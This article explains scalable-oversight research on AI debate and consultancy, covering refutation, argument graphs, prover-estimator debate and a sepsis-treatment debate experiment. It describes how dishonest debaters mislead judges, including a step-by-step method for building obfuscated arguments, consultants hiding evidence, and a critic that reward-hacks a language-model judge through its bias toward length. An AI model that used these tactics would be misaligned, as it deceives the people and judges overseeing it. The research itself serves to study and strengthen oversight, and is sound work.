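# Measuring whether an AI agent's supporting evidence survives refutation and matches human preferences

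## What it means for an agent's evidence to hold up

An AI agent can support a recommendation or claim with evidence, such as a patient's blood pressure, a quotation from a document or a link to a source. The person acting on the recommendation usually cannot check all the information the agent had, and so relies on the evidence it chose. Measuring how good that evidence is belongs to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on how people, or weaker AI systems acting for them, can supervise systems that know more than they do. In much of this work, as in a trial, one side presents evidence, the other side attacks it, and a third party who knows less than either decides.

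### Agent, refuter, judge, and the people behind the judge

Suppose a hospital patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor must choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and the hospital has recorded forty-four measurements of the patient's condition. An AI agent recommends a high dose of vasopressors and cites three of these measurements: low blood pressure, raised blood lactate and poor urine output. A second agent argues for more fluid and a lower dose of vasopressors, citing a fast pulse, the small amount of fluid given so far, and good oxygen levels. Somebody who sees only these six measurements then decides which treatment is better supported. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) ran a similar experiment on the records of 18,585 patients.

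The first agent makes the claim and chooses the evidence. The second agent, the refuter, replies to try to get the judge to reject the claim. It can attack the claim itself, the evidence, or the link between them. In the hospital case, the three numbers are accurate, so the refuter attacks the link, arguing that low blood pressure in a patient who has had hardly any fluid may be a reason to give fluid. The refuter isn't necessarily right, and a reply that persuades the judge to reject the better treatment still counts as a successful refutation.

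The judge is whoever sees the arguments and decides. The verdict should reflect the preferences of a particular group of people, here presumably doctors, or the patient. The distinction between the judge and these people hardly matters when a single doctor fills both roles, but it matters in most large experiments because people have limited time to judge cases. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most cases. It also suggests checking the model by showing the same exchange to it and to a person, then comparing their verdicts. The judge in the sepsis experiment is a small neural network of this kind, and its "human preference" is an assumption that a human judge would always favour the treatment the clinician actually gave. Whether the treating doctor is the right person to ask is a separate question.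 *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls the choice of whose preferences count the "preference payload" and leaves it outside its technical programme.

### Four questions that come apart

The agent's three measurements raise four questions. Do they convince the judge? Do they still convince the judge after the refuter replies? Do they lead to the judgment the relevant people would make themselves? And is the claim true, so that this patient would do better on the high dose? In easy cases all four questions have the same answer, which is probably why people treat them as one question.

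Evidence that convinces a judge can fail once an opponent replies to it. Irving and his co-authors give the example of two agents debating where someone should go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first agent then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, but the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because each reply can change whether the evidence seems to hold up, saying that it "survived refutation" means little without specifying who tried to refute it and how many turns the debate lasted. Irving and colleagues propose asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the final statement still changes the verdict, the debate has not settled the question.

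Evidence for a false claim can also survive every reply if the refuter is poor at the job. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people argue about hard reading-comprehension questions in front of judges who had not read the story. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the person defending the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Better refuters would reduce these errors but might not eliminate them. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a dishonest agent can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that its opponent cannot find the false one, even when both sides know that there is one.

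Agreement with people doesn't prove that an answer is true either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) built their test questions so that a false belief can make the wrong answer seem right. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to accept that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when in fact it constrained an existing market. Because this person would have picked the wrong answer unaided, an agent that argues for it starts with an advantage over one that argues for the truth.

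Sometimes the fourth question has no answer apart from the third. The best vacation, for example, is the one the traveller would want on reflection. In sepsis, there is a fact about which dose is best, but the records directly show only what happened under the dose the patient received. This affects how to read judge accuracy, the most common measure in the field, which is the share of cases in which the judge picks the option that the experimenters labelled right. If the label is ground truth (an answer the experimenters know independently of any judge), 85% accuracy means that the judge was right 85% of the time. But some labels are a doctor's recorded choice, and then it means that the judge agreed with the doctor 85% of the time.

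### Debate and consultancy

Researchers have mostly studied these questions with two procedures. In one, called debate, two agents argue before a judge. Either they defend opposing answers, or one gives an answer and the other attacks it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the second format in its mathematics experiments. A debater's win rate, the share of debates it wins, measures how persuasive it is but does not by itself show that it is correct.

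In a consultancy, a single agent argues for one answer with no opponent, though the judge may ask questions. Michael and his co-authors introduced it as the comparison condition for debate and tried to make the comparison fair. The judge sees two possible answers in both conditions, and a coin toss decides which one the consultant must defend. The consultant may write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge gets the same amount of material in either condition. In both, the judge decides when to stop and incurs a small penalty for each extra round. Quotations from the story are highlighted as verbatim, so debaters and consultants could choose misleading quotations but could not invent them. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In about half of the consultancy errors, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent with access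 to the same story could have exposed.

Experimenters also run "open consultancy", in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, as an ordinary assistant does, instead of being made to defend the wrong one half the time. The results are hard to interpret. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that current language models are already fairly truthful, so judges can be highly accurate even under a procedure that provides no real oversight. It proposes measuring how much better an agent does when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. If the judge believes everything, the agent does equally well in both cases, and the measured difference is zero.

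Most users are also in a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person acts as the judge in a consultancy when they ask one model a question, read its reasons, ask a follow-up question and then decide whether to accept the answer. Nobody in that conversation is assigned to point out what the model left out.

### The 2018 proposal and its premise

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using debate to supervise AI because of a difficulty with training on human approval. People can demonstrate some tasks and recognise success at others they cannot perform, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. But for harder tasks, even the finished answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could be trained to point out flaws, but its criticisms may also be flawed, as may any criticisms of those. In a debate,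 two agents continue this exchange until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to settle.

In a debate, two agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and declares a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win as often as possible. Neither agent has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Later experiments, including consultancy, usually assign the sides because experimenters want to see what happens when an agent lies. After training, the agent can answer questions without a debate.

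A short exchange can give the judge evidence about a question with thousands of relevant considerations. The paper explains this by comparing the exchange to a game of Go. The best first move depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, which no novice could survey. But a novice can watch two strong players finish one game and count the score. The result is evidence about the whole tree because each player had every reason to steer towards the other's weakest point.

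Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives a precise way to compare evidence from one agent with evidence that must survive a refuter. Suppose a judge H can check simple statements quickly. With one agent, the judge can verify an answer to question q if some supporting material x passes the check, written ∃x H(q, x). With a refuter, some x must pass whatever reply y the refuter chooses, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further round adds another alternation of "there exists" and "for all". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect players can lead such a judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

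Counting primes illustrates the mechanism. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some huge number, and divides her total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of those counts must be false, and Bob names that half. They repeat this with the half Bob named. If the huge number has a hundred binary digits, about a hundred halvings leave a single integer, which the judge tests for primality. The judge can therefore settle a count that nobody could verify by hand, using only some addition and one easy check. However, the theorem assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and always knows which half has the false count.

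The 2018 paper contains one experiment, which closely resembles the later hospital case. Two programs see an image of a handwritten digit, but the judge does not. One program names the true digit, the other commits to a false one, and they take turns revealing single pixels, six in total. The revealed pixels are always accurate, but a program can choose them to mislead. The judge was an image classifier that identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. When the programs chose the pixels, it identified the true digit for 88.9% of images, even though the dishonest program was counted as the winner if any of the nine possible false digits succeeded. When the dishonest program did not have to commit to one digit in advance, the judge identified 74.4% correctly.

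The whole proposal rests on the premise that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, an agent trying to win should tell the truth, because its opponent will refute any lie. The paper treats whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question and gives several reasons for worry. One is that a judge may refuse to abandon a false belief held from the start. Another is that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds very much like training it to deceive.

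Leike and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, highlighted two doubts later that year. The first is whether the premise holds outside "domains of easily fact-checkable statements". Brown-Cohen and his co-authors describe a favourable case, in which one agent writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, and the coder traces the steps. The dispute narrows to how a library behaves, and then to which version is installed, which the judge settles by looking up the version number. A disagreement over a sepsis dose may not narrow in this way. All six measurements are accurate, but the two sides disagree about how much weight each deserves. The refuter may then have good reasons but no single false statement to point to.

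Their second doubt is whether people can judge correctly between debaters who are much better than they are at persuasion and deception. Even if every lie had a short, decisive refutation, the judge would still have to recognise it as decisive when the other side has a fluent answer. Making refuters stronger does not obviously help, because in a contest between equals the liar gets stronger too. Carro and colleagues report that tests since 2018 have given mixed results on both points. In their own study, debate helped human judges but mostly did not help weaker language models acting as judges.

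### What people do with the verdict

One practical use of a judge's verdict is to decide whether to trust an agent, either on one occasion, as when a doctor accepts a recommended dose, or in general, as when a hospital decides whether to install the system. In this use, the harm from wrong verdicts is proportional to how often they occur. If the judge errs in one case out of ten, and the agent's arguments don't change, the hospital can at least estimate how much harm to expect.

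The second use is as a reward in training, where the error rate changes as the agent learns. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to do more of whatever earned a high score. This teaches the agent to do the task where the judge is sound, but also to exploit any weakness in the judge, which is known as reward hacking. Michael and colleagues point out that if the people giving the scores cannot tell true answers from false ones, a model trained on their approval learns to sound truthful, whether or not it is. AI judges also have weaknesses. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues let a critic write at any length to persuade a language-model judge that a solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic was soon winning on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers.

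## Formal definitions of evidence that survives refutation

A good reason can be defeated, which means that it stops supporting its conclusion when we learn something new. For example, if a wall looks red, you may presume that it is red until you find out that all the light in the room is red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, this idea comes from Roderick Chisholm, and John Pollock developed it into a theory of how reasons fail.

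### Rebutting and undercutting

Pollock called a reason of this kind "prima facie", meaning that it creates a presumption that further information can defeat. *Justification and Defeat* separates two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, such as the painter's word that she painted the wall white. An undercutting defeater, such as the red light, is a reason to doubt the link between the evidence and the conclusion. The red light gives you no reason to think the wall isn't red, since red walls also look red in red light.

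In the hospital case, low blood pressure is a prima facie reason for a high dose of vasopressors. A heart condition that would make the high dose dangerous rebuts the recommendation. The refuter's point about the lack of fluid undercuts it, because lack of fluid could also explain the low pressure.

A rebuttal gives the judge a reason to favour the other treatment, while an undercutting reply should return the judge to whatever seemed right before hearing about the blood pressure, which may well have been the high dose. An experiment that makes the judge pick one of two treatments, and records only the pick, cannot distinguish these reactions.

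### Arguments as a graph

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, sought a scientific account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." He ignores what arguments contain and represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. One can draw the arguments as points and the attacks as arrows between them.

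A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if, whenever some argument attacks it, a member of the set attacks the attacker. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and all its members are acceptable with respect to it. An admissible set therefore answers every attack from outside.

Suppose that the dispute over the sepsis patient contains four arguments:

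- A: The patient's blood pressure is low, so give a high dose of vasopressors.
- B: The patient has had hardly any fluid, which would explain the low pressure.
- C: According to the ambulance record, the crew gave two litres of fluid on the way.
- D: That ambulance record belongs to a different patient.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. The set {A} is not admissible, because B attacks A and nothing in the set attacks B. Adding C counters B, but {A, C} is still not admissible, because D attacks C and nothing in the set attacks D. {A, C, D} is not admissible either, because it contains both D and C, which D attacks. The set {B, D} is admissible, because only C attacks B, D attacks C, and nothing attacks D.

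Dung also gives a procedure for finding what a cautious reasoner should accept. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, then repeatedly adds every argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already accepted. Here it starts with D and adds B, because D attacks C. It cannot add A, because B attacks A and neither B nor D attacks B. The procedure therefore stops at {B, D}, which Dung calls the grounded extension. Before anyone noticed the name on the ambulance record, it would have accepted C and then A. Because of the filing error, it no longer accepts the case for the high dose, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient's blood pressure.

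Suppose D is instead a nurse's statement that the ambulance crew gave no fluid. This contradicts the record, so C and D attack each other. Every argument is now attacked, so the cautious procedure accepts none of them. There are two largest admissible sets, {A, C} and {B, D}, which Dung calls preferred extensions. A less cautious reasoner could adopt either. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, whose being a Quaker suggests that he was a pacifist, while his being a Republican suggests that he was not.

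Whether the case for the high dose survives therefore depends on how strict the standard is, because argument A belongs to one of the preferred extensions but not to the stricter grounded extension. The graph also doesn't represent how strong each piece of evidence is. Whoever draws it can account for a very reliable nurse or a doubtful record only by leaving out an arrow.

### The debate game

Sukovic and Radanovic replace the arrows with a judge's score. They want evidence that contains the key information behind a decision, is short enough for a person to take in, and is hard to refute, meaning that further facts about the patient would not change the person's judgment. Showing a doctor all forty-four measurements would leave no further facts to add, but the doctor might not be able to make sense of so many.

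Their game begins with a patient's condition and two competing treatments, a and b. One player argues for each. The players take turns revealing a single measurement from the patient's record, and neither may reveal one that is already on the table. Both can see the whole record and everything revealed so far. Play stops after a fixed, even number of turns, for example three each. The judge, who sees only the revealed evidence e, then gives each treatment a number, J(a, e) and J(b, e), for how well that evidence justifies it. The player arguing for a receives

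- +1 if J(a, e) > J(b, e),
- 0 if the two scores are equal,
- −1 if J(a, e) < J(b, e),

and the other player receives the opposite amount.

A strategy σ is a complete plan for what to reveal in every situation that can arise. The value of the game is

max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of U(a, b, e),

where U is the first player's payoff and e is the evidence that the two plans produce. The first player chooses the plan whose worst outcome is best. This is a numerical version of the ∃x ∀y formula in the 2018 debate proposal. If the value is +1, the first player has a way of choosing evidence that wins whatever the opponent reveals. Since the game is finite and hides nothing from either player, the value always exists, and one can in principle compute it by reasoning backwards from the last turn.

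In practice the tree is large, with about five billion possible sequences for forty-four measurements and six turns. The judge ignores the order of the evidence, but that still leaves about seven million final sets for one patient at one moment and one pair of treatments, so Sukovic and Radanovic trained neural networks to approximate good play.

The players in this game can only reveal measurements. The refuter cannot argue that a blood-pressure cuff was faulty, or explain to the judge why a shortage of fluid matters. One measurement "attacks" another only in the sense that adding it lowers the judge's score for the first treatment relative to the second. The game therefore tests whether the measurements that one side left out would have changed the verdict, which is narrower than testing refutation in general.

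### An example with four pieces of evidence

An agent that expects no reply only has to find the evidence that maximizes J(a, e). A small example shows how this can go wrong.

In this example, each side reveals one piece of evidence, and the agent goes first. The agent can show P or R, and the opponent can reply with Q or S. P might be the low blood pressure and Q the small amount of fluid so far. The numbers are the judge's score for the agent's treatment minus the score for the rival treatment, so a positive number means the agent wins.

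| The agent shows | No reply | Opponent shows Q | Opponent shows S | Worst case after a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +3 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| R | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

S takes one point off whatever the agent has shown. Q takes four points off P and none off R. An agent working alone shows P, because +3 is higher than +2. An agent using the max-min rule shows R, because R's worst case is +1 and P's is −1. Under Sukovic and Radanovic's scoring, where only the sign counts, an agent that shows R is guaranteed to win, while one that shows P loses to a competent opponent.

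The results depend on the refuter's competence. Suppose a weak refuter shows Q only a fifth of the time and otherwise shows S. P then has an average margin of +1.4 and R has +1.2. An agent that learned from average margins would keep showing P against this refuter, or against any other that showed Q less than a quarter of the time. Survival rate, the share of initially accepted claims that the judge still accepts after the reply, instead ranks R above P, at 100% to 80%. Survival measured against a weak refuter may therefore still give the right ranking, but the 80% overstates P's robustness, since its survival rate against a good refuter is zero.

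The order of play also matters. If the opponent goes first, the agent can answer Q with R and S with P, and end up two points ahead either way. Sukovic and Radanovic choose at random which player begins.

### What has to be known, found and understood

Dung's definitions apply to a fixed set of arguments, and the debate game applies to a fixed set of evidence. A fixed set suits a hospital record with forty-four entries, although neither side can use an allergy that nobody recorded. It suits a dispute over economic policy much less well, because nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant.

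The minimum in the max-min formula is taken over all possible replies, including those no actual refuter would find. In the example, P fails because Q is available. If finding Q took a century of computation, P would still fail under the formula, even though it would win every actual debate.

Finally, the judge has to understand the reply. A judge who doesn't know that a shortage of fluid lowers blood pressure will see no reason to mark P down when Q appears. P then survives by definition, because J's judgment is the game's only standard. Neither definition refers to ground truth, so evidence for the worse treatment can pass both tests.

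### When nobody can find the flaw

Experiments with people cast doubt on the requirement that a refuter can find the decisive reply. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between humans, with human judges, on physics questions such as what happens to a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters were often evasive, so the researchers had each debater state a set of claims and the opponent object to some of them. The next round then dealt with a single disputed claim. This structure and other changes fixed several problems, but the researchers could not fix one, which they called obfuscated arguments.

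This is the dishonest tactic mentioned earlier, in which both sides know the argument has a false step but neither can find it. Because only a few of the many steps are wrong, the honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Any step the judge examines will almost certainly be correct.

Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can build an obfuscated argument. The debater starts with the answer they have to defend and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest person would say, and should support the answer if the judge assumes it. The debater argues that the subclaim is true, then defends it in the same way, with a further subclaim. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected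 a number of false premises that make the answer easy to defend. The debater never needs to know which premises are false, so their opponent can't learn it from their behaviour.

Judges can't simply distrust long arguments, because true conclusions sometimes need them, and a dishonest opponent can object to a sound argument in exactly the same words that an honest one would use against a flawed argument. If a hundred steps must all hold and each has an independent 1% chance of error, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound. So a judge who can't tell 99% from certainty at each step can't tell whether to accept the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano laid out parts of two honest arguments, each with around thirty steps and less than half of the argument written down. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at the end of a branch, which they considered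 probably unreasonable.

For example, the number RSA-2048 is the product of two enormous primes that nobody has found, although a quick test shows that it is not prime. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X either. One of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob always knew which half contained the false count, but here he doesn't know which statement is false, so the debate can't start. Barnes and Christiano don't think that this trick would fool a judge, because the honest argument (a proof that the quick test works) looks so different from the dishonest one. They believed that they could build less conspicuous versions for all the physics questions they were studying.

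They give worked examples but don't report how often these fooled judges. They also found it less clear how much the tactic added in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater can already be ambiguous or distract from weak points. Still, the examples show that failure to find a flaw in an argument may reflect its length more than its quality.

Both sides could write out their whole argument in steps that a person can check, which would solve the problem for short arguments but not in general. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer by a fairly short computation whose human-checkable version is far too long to produce. Barnes and Christiano make a similar point about human experts, who can often be 90% confident for good reasons, such as a feel for the subject built up over many cases, without being able to write a proof that a layperson could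 follow.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would be likely to expose a bad one. This holds for short arguments and for arguments that fail only if many steps are faulty. It is a much weaker claim than the original theorem, which covered everything in PSPACE but assumed debaters had unlimited computing power. With debaters limited to efficient computation, they expected debate to reach only the class MA, which contains problems whose answers have a reasonably short written proof that an efficient, randomised procedure can check.

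### Betting on where the doubt is misplaced

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate to avoid this problem, since the refuter does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down further, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains.

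Suppose Alice has written software and Bob gives only a 30% chance that one function works. Alice says this is too low and divides the function into parts. If Bob's probabilities for the parts now imply an 80% chance that the function works, he has contradicted himself, and Alice earns a reward proportional to the gap of 50 percentage points. If he sticks to his low estimate, the dispute continues until a person checks a small piece of code and finds that Bob was wrong. Alice earns a reward only if she correctly named the direction of his error. The rewards grow each round, so a late success outweighs any earlier losses.

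Alice earns almost nothing from an obfuscated argument, because she can't find a subclaim where Bob's doubt is badly misplaced. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which one. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten further subclaims in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Not knowing where the flaw is therefore hurts the side making the argument, whereas in an ordinary debate it protects that side.

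The guarantee for honest provers requires that Alice can answer every subclaim she introduces and that her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only limited doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated.

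Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out ρ for the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, supposing that two-thirds did. The most damaging possibility is a fault that overturns a random quarter of the favourable studies at once, which is just enough to remove the majority. Each favourable study then has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. In an argument of ten steps that must all hold, a single faulty step in an unknown place also makes the conclusion fail. Each step has only a 10% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 10.

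An honest Alice's expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth to which she has to break the argument down. At a depth of three, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. Smaller payoffs are harder to tell from noise, and the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d.

Even if a dishonest Alice uses unstable arguments and subclaims that nobody can answer, Bob can limit her expected payoff, averaged over many questions, to roughly the honest minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. He needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that stays manageable if she offers only a few subclaims at a time. Each additional subclaim multiplies the computing power he needs by about eight, because he has to consider every combination of true and false answers.

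The drawback is that Alice can lose even when her claim is true. If the only argument she can find depends on every step being right, as a mathematical proof does, Bob can defeat it by slightly doubting many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their procedure can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one, and they suggest that computers could check the mathematical parts separately. A recommendation for a sepsis dose would hold up better if several measurements supported it independently than if any single wrong reading would invalidate it.

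The result is also entirely theoretical so far. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by describing a procedure that would need the true answers to run, so it is not yet known whether ordinary training would find him. A good average also does not guarantee that any single verdict is correct. In July 2026 the researchers corrected the main theorem because their earlier version defined stability in a way that did not support the proof.

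### Recording what evidence has withstood

All these definitions concern a single debate, but a system that argues repeatedly could also keep a history for each piece of evidence. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, built such a system for questions such as "Does free will exist?", where they hold that better reasoning could in principle overturn any answer. Several copies of OpenAI's o4-mini language model argue from different philosophical standpoints. Each copy stores its position as separate entries for definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and every entry has a strength between 0 and 1. An evidence entry also includes its source, original strength and number of consecutive successful defences.

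In each round, the agents challenge one another's entries. A challenger must label the attack as rebutting, undercutting or undermining (attacking a premise, such as an unreliable source). The owner of the entry replies, and another copy of the model scores both sides. A side wins the exchange if it leads by a set threshold. Otherwise, the exchange counts as unresolved.

After a successful defence, the system updates the strength s of the entry from its original value s₀ by the rule

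new s = min(s + 0.02, s₀ + 0.15, 1).

A piece of evidence that starts with a strength of 0.60 reaches 0.74 after seven successful defences and 0.75 after the eighth, and further successes don't raise it. Its strength can't exceed that of the weakest definition it depends on. Agents may not raise the strength of an existing entry on their own authority.

If the challenger wins, the owner must weaken its position and record the objection as a "counterposition", along with its best response so far. The owner cannot mark that response as sufficient in the same step. An unresolved exchange becomes an open question attached to the entry, which opponents can pursue in later rounds.

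This record is more informative than a single verdict, but it keeps the text of an objection only when the challenge succeeds. A successful defence leaves only a slightly higher strength score, so readers must check the transcript to find out what the evidence withstood. The increase is 0.02 whether the challenge was weak or strong. When an agent successfully defends a claim, the system also raises the strength of the entries beneath it, so evidence can gain strength from a debate in which nobody challenged it directly.

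Giovannelli and Kent use "truth" to mean the most defensible position, and their experiments show how much this depends on the judge's instructions. An agent arguing as an empiricist debated free will with one arguing as a believer in the supernatural, ten times under each of three sets of judging instructions. The empiricist dominated when the judge scored only logic, because the other agent could not meet demands for testable predictions. When the judge instead scored only ethics, by a standard of universal duties, the believer in the supernatural came out ahead with similar arguments.

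## The sepsis experiment: training an opponent to refute the evidence

Sukovic and Radanovic tested the evidence for a sepsis treatment by training neural networks to refute it. They adapted their design from the 2018 pixel game.

### The pixel experiment

Irving and colleagues took their digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They first trained the judge alone, on images that showed only a few randomly chosen pixels of the pen strokes, and then kept it fixed. Training it together with the debaters would have required telling it the true digit during the game, and debate is supposed to work without that.

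The debaters were search programs that needed no training. Before each move, a program simulated 10,000 continuations, used the judge to determine their outcomes, and played the move it had explored most. Nobody could consult a human judge this often, so the results show roughly what ideal debaters could do with this particular judge.

With four pixels instead of six, the judge's accuracy still rose from 48.2% to 85.2% against a liar who had to name a false digit in advance. The full results also depend on who moves first:

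| Pixels shown | First to move | Accuracy if the liar can change digits | Accuracy if the liar must commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

The debater who moves second has an advantage, because the opponent can't reply to the last pixel. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) generalises the pixel game to any question that depends on a list of facts, which the debaters reveal one at a time. It shows that if the order of play alone can shift the judge's final belief by some amount, the debate can leave an error of at least half that amount. A large effect of playing order is therefore a warning sign, and researchers can look for it without knowing the right answers. The pixel results fit this, since the order of play mattered by 14 to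 17 percentage points when the liar could change digits and accuracy was poor, compared with about three points when the liar had to commit and accuracy was high.

The successful lies mostly claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the debaters could only reveal pixels that had ink, so an honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. Some lies therefore survived because the rules did not let the honest debater use a refutation that existed.

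### The patients and the judge

Sukovic and Radanovic used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and selected the 18,585 patients who met the current clinical definition of sepsis. Slightly more than 6% of patients died. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, about thirteen per patient. At each step, the record contains forty changing measurements, such as heart rate, blood acidity and fluid balance, along with the patient's age, gender, weight and whether they were on a ventilator. Any of these forty-four entries can serve as evidence. Each treatment combines one of five levels of intravenous fluid (none, or one of four dose bands) with one of five levels of vasopressors, which makes twenty-five treatments.

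The researchers then built a set of preferences by pairing the treatment the clinician gave at each step with one of the other twenty-four, chosen at random, and labelling the clinician's treatment as preferred. They used 70% of the data for training and 15% for tuning, and report their results on the remaining 15%.

The judge is a neural network with two layers of 256 units. Its input is a treatment, the values of six measurements, and a list showing which six they are, so that it can tell a hidden value from a real zero. Its output is the score J from the debate game, and the scores for two treatments a and b, given the evidence e, imply a probability that a is the preferred one:

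P(a preferred to b) = exp J(a, e) / (exp J(a, e) + exp J(b, e)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training raised the probability of the clinician's treatment, using six new randomly drawn measurements each time. On the test data, the judge picked the clinician's treatment in 65% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

This judge was trained only on randomly selected evidence. Kovařík and Carey point out that the judge in their own model has the same limitation, since it doesn't account for the possibility that someone chose the evidence strategically. A doctor who knew that an advocate had picked the six numbers might wonder why blood lactate wasn't among them. The network wasn't trained to treat that omission as a clue, because chance alone decided which values were missing from its training examples.

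### Three agents

All the arguing agents have the same basic design. A network takes as input the patient's whole record, the treatment it has to defend, and the measurements already revealed to the judge, then picks one more measurement to reveal. The agents were all trained by reinforcement learning, but they differ in the opponent they trained against.

The isolated agent practised alone. It learned to choose the measurements that gave the clinician's treatment the highest possible score.

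The self-play agent debated a frozen copy of itself, which defended the other treatment. The researchers replaced the copy with the current version every 100,000 training steps, 500 times in total.

The maxmin agent's opponent was a separate network. In each of 500 cycles, the agent trained for 4,000 steps and the opponent then trained for 100,000. The extra training let the opponent specialise against the agent's current strategy, so the agent had to learn to defend against a very strong adversary.

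When any of the three agents chose all six measurements, the judge's accuracy rose from 65% to nearly 90%. However, the researchers told each agent which treatment was labeled "preferred", so a judge that always accepted the agent's case would have scored 100%. The unopposed accuracy therefore measures how persuasive the agents are when they defend the clinician's choice, and gives little evidence of whether the judge can tell a good case from a bad one.

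The researchers also used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a common method for explaining a model's output, to choose the evidence. SHAP credits each input according to how much the output changes when that input is added to various combinations of the others. They applied it to networks that recommend sepsis treatments and showed the judge the six measurements with the most credit. Accuracy was about 70%, only slightly better than with random measurements.

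But SHAP is meant to identify what influenced the network that chose the treatment, while the arguing agents had spent their whole training learning what influences the judge. The low score means SHAP's measurements are less persuasive to this judge, though they could still be the more faithful account of why the network recommended a dose.

### The confuser replies

To test whether each agent's evidence survived refutation, Sukovic and Radanovic froze the agent so it could no longer learn, then trained a separate opponent against it, which they call a confuser. The confuser earned a reward whenever the judge preferred the randomly drawn treatment to the clinician's. In each of 1,000 debates, the agent and the confuser revealed three measurements each.

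| Who chose the evidence | Judge accuracy with no reply | Judge accuracy after the confuser's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 65% | not tested |
| SHAP | about 70% | not tested |
| Isolated agent | about 90% | 38% |
| Self-play agent | about 90% | about 85% |
| Maxmin agent | about 90% | about 85% |

The three agents look equally good until an opponent replies to their evidence. The judge then sides against the isolated agent in most cases and prefers a randomly drawn treatment to the one the doctor gave. With 1,000 debates, the choice of patients adds only two or three percentage points of uncertainty, too little to explain the gap.

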